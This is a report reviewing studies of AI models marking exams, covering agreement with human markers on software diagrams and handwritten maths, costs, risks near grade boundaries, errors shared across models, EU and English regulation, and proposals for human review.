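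In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), six open models marked 92 software diagrams from a first-year exam. The diagrams use boxes for the parts of a system and lines for the relations between them. Numbers at the ends of a line, called multiplicities, show how many of each part can be related. For example, a charging station can have many ports, but each port belongs to one station. Teaching assistants marked the pictures on 40 criteria, each worth up to one point. The models marked only written descriptions, which a program generated from the students' drawing files.

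GLM 4.7 agreed with the assistants most often, on 88.6% of the individual marks. Across the models, agreement was 97.5% on whether a box was present, 84.7% on relations and 82.7% on multiplicities. Agreement fell to between 55% and 60% on three criteria about a "Maintenance Operator", which the exam text introduces near the end. The paper suggests that models attend less to late material, but it did not test this by moving the passage. A loosely worded criterion or a fault in the written description could also explain the drop.

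The conversion program sometimes corrected a student's layout, for example when a multiplicity was in the wrong label. It could not match free text to the line it belonged to, so the models did not receive some information that the assistants could see.

Handwriting adds another obstacle. In *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) inserted typical mistakes into correct solutions to 609 school mathematics problems, along with some harmless changes such as a renamed variable. People then copied the resulting solutions by hand and photographed them, producing 2,244 images. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to say whether each solution contained an error and, if so, find and correct it.

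The best score for detecting errors was 67%, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro produced a correct solution in up to 77% of cases. A model can do this by solving the problem from the beginning, without noticing where the student went wrong. That is of limited use to an examiner, who has to find the mistake to know which later marks it affects.

Most of the difficulty came from reading mathematics in an image, and only a small part came from the handwriting. Four models found the error in roughly 39% to 45% of solutions when they were handwritten, 44% to 51% when the same text was printed in an image, and 59% to 66% when the models received it as typed text. These models date from 2024. Current models read images much better, so the scores don't show how well current models would mark handwriting.

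The handwriting test includes 108 solutions in which an early mistake carries through to later steps. However, the AI only has to find and correct the mistake, not decide how many marks the later steps deserve. None of these studies directly measures how well AI applies error carried forward.

### Average errors and individual grades

The main arguments for AI marking are speed and cost. In a Munich course of about 300 students, where lecturers have little time for individual feedback, 70 students could get individual comments on 38 exercises as soon as they finished. Yeadon and colleagues list prices of $0.20 to $5.00 per million input tokens. At 2,000 tokens per answer, marking 16 answers from each of 1,000 students would cost between about $6 and $160, far less than human checking.

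The results on structured questions also suggest that the models could be useful for marking practice tests, or for helping a teacher see which topics a class has misunderstood. The models ranked answers in roughly the right order even without a solution, and they marked more accurately when given a correct solution or a detailed rubric.

AI marking errors matter more for a student near a grade boundary. In the software diagram exam, GLM 4.7's totals differed from the assistants' by an average of 3.2 points out of 40. If these differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, a student who deserved two points more than the pass mark would have about a 31% chance of failing. The real risk would be higher, because GLM 4.7 tended to mark too low.

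In the Linux exam, Gemini failed 36 students, within the instructors' range of 34 to 39. But this total doesn't show whether Gemini and the instructors failed the same students. If Gemini wrongly failed five students and wrongly passed five others, the total would not change. Similarly, the calibrated olympiad judge in the earlier section matched the experts more closely on totals than on individual subparts.

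Marking errors can cancel out in a student's total only if some marks are too high and others too low. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* suggests that errors did cancel out in the diagram exam, but five of the six models marked clearly more harshly than the assistants. Qwen3-80B gave 0.087 points too little per criterion on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole exam. Its average error on the total was 4.4 points, so most of the error came from harsh marking. Adding a fixed number of points would help the average student but would give too many points to anyone the model had marked fairly.

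A single model may also repeat a marking error for every student in a cohort who gives the same answer, whereas if 20 examiners share the marking, one examiner's misunderstanding affects only a twentieth of the scripts. Using several models doesn't fully solve this, because they sometimes all give the same wrong mark. One question in the physics study asks how much longer a 100-metre football field is than a 100-yard one. All five models gave zero for 9.361 yards because the official answer is 9.4 yards. Another question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. All five gave full marks to an answer that left out the air pressure above the water and was nearly seven times too small.

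Supplying the solution cut the number of wrong answers that all five models gave full marks from 13 to 2, but the number of right answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a solution helps models spot wrong numbers but also makes them more likely to reject valid answers that differ from it.

Students may not notice such mistakes. About 7% of GPT-4's comments on the Munich mock exam contained an error, but 93% of the students who rated the comments found them useful. GPT-4 also erred more often where students most needed help, with errors in 11% of comments on wrong answers and under 3% of comments on right ones.

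### Rules in the EU and England

The EU's AI Act classifies exam marking as a high-risk use of AI. Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", including when the results steer a student's further learning. This wording seems broad enough to include practice tests that guide revision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use. Such systems are high-risk because they can determine the course of a person's education and career, according to the Commission's *Education and vocational training* page.

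The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems in a 2026 amending law, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. A university that buys marking software now therefore has little official detail on what it will need to do.

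Having a teacher check the marks doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The rules still require human involvement. Other uses of AI in exams may fall outside the class. *EU AI Act*, an article for the assessment industry, says administrative support and drafting content may raise different questions.

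The EU act regulates AI marking as a high-risk use but does not ban it. England is stricter about who awards the mark. Yeadon and colleagues report that Ofqual, the exam regulator, considers that using AI alone to award marks does not comply with current regulations. AI could still assist a human examiner or check the examiner's marks afterwards.

### Passing on earlier answers

To apply error carried forward, a marking system needs the whole question, the student's earlier answers and a mark scheme that identifies which marks allow it. The system can then work out what each later answer should be, given the student's earlier ones, such as 5.25 N for the student who found 1.75 m/s². An ordinary program can do this calculation, so the model only has to judge the method.

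In computing exams, an examiner could check answers more directly by running the student's commands in order on a copy of the exam server and looking at the files they produce. In the backup example, the read-only copy of notes.txt would be there whatever the folder was called. A model would still be useful for deciding how much partial credit to give a command that fails.

Nobody has yet measured how much seeing the earlier answers helps the marker. The obvious test is to mark the same linked scripts twice, with and without those answers, and compare both sets of marks with those of human examiners. The test should include scripts with serious early mistakes, because the extra context could also mislead the marker. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, reading a flawed solution made several models more likely to make similar mistakes, and a marker affected this way might accept bad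 working.

### Checking that the figure arrived

A marking system can lose a figure without anyone noticing. In the Korean exam test, the free version of Perplexity at least left a question blank when it could not recover the figure. But the models in the *Mirage* experiments often described missing images, and a marking system that did the same might comment confidently on a graph it never received.

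Software can check that an image is attached and large enough to read. It can also ask the model for something that appears only in the image, such as the axis labels or the number of boxes, and a person or program can compare the reply with the original. These checks would catch a missing or unreadable figure, but a model can read the labels correctly and still misread the height of a line. If the model also lists the values it has read before giving a mark, an examiner can check them against the student's graph in a few seconds.

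The university behind the diagram study has addressed part of the problem, the trouble with free text, in a new version of its drawing software, but the experiment took place too early to include it.

### Human review

Checking every answer by hand would remove most of the saving, so the studies propose ways of choosing which ones to check. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* proposes that a model mark the criteria for whether each box is present, which make up about 40% of the rubric, and that teaching assistants check relations and multiplicities. The large difference in agreement between these types of criteria supports this division, but the paper doesn't test how well the combined system works. It also suggests the reverse, with the assistants marking first and the model pointing out possible mistakes. That would fit Ofqual's position more easily.

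Yeadon and colleagues propose sending an answer to a person when the models disagree about it. On the school and textbook questions without solutions, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total error. If people marked those answers instead, the models' average error would fall from 12.7% of the available marks across all answers to 6.5% across the rest.

The method works much worse on longer questions. The correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.85 on the school and textbook questions but only 0.40 on the Durham exam questions, which are more like the multi-part questions in real exams. On plots, the correlation was 0.13, and choosing answers by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

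Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. The answer of 9.361 yards would never reach a human examiner, and neither would a consistent answer that every model rejected for not matching the official solution. To find such mistakes, examiners would need to mark a random sample of the answers on which the models agree, preferably without seeing the models' marks first. If they found a shared mistake, they could search the whole cohort for the same answer and correct every affected mark.
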